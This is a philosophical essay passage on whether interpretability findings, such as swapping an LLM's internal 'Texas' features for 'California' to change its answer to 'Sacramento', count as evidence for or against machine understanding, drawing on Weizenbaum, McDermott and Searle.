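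Weizenbaum concluded that people who write "artificially intelligent" programs set out to fool others. He proposed measuring their success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on. He added that programs so complex that their own programmers lose track of them "obviously have the highest IQ's".

By that measure an LLM would score very well, since its developers can't explain most of what it does. The joke is a good warning against treating a system's opacity as a sign that it understands. But whether an explanation of how an LLM works would be evidence against its understanding depends on what the explanation contains.

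We can explain DOCTOR's reply to "Men are all alike" without mentioning anything that stands for men or for similarity. But to explain the language model's answer "Austin", we need a step that stands for Texas, because otherwise we couldn't predict that changing that step to California would produce "Sacramento". If we dismissed the step merely because researchers had found it, that would be an example of the AI effect.

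The result does not depend on the researchers' label "Texas". A sceptic could follow McDermott's advice and rename the features G0034, and replacing them with the features found with the Oakland prompt would still change the answer to "Sacramento". A better objection is that the same swap would work in a program with two tables, one of cities and their states and one of states and their capitals. Changing Texas to California between the two look-ups would produce "Sacramento", but nobody would say that the tables understood geography.

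An internal step that stands for Texas is therefore not enough for understanding. If understanding is a grasp of connections, it also matters how many other things the model can do with that step. Replacing France with China gives better evidence than the single Dallas example, because one change affected answers about a capital, a language and a continent. However, the low success rate across other subjects limits how much understanding this result is evidence for.

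Explanations can also count against understanding. Suppose researchers traced the norvane answers and found that "freezes" and "shrinks" led straight to "sinks", without any step resembling a comparison of weights. They would then have good reason to say the LLM had used a shortcut, even though it had answered correctly. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the network that predicted orbits.

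Having a mechanism doesn't count against understanding, since brains have mechanisms too. Someone who accepts this but denies that an LLM can understand has to say which difference between the two mechanisms matters. Searle's answer was the brain's biological powers. If he was right, tracing an LLM's features could never show that it understands, because it has the wrong kind of mechanism, not because that mechanism has been explained.
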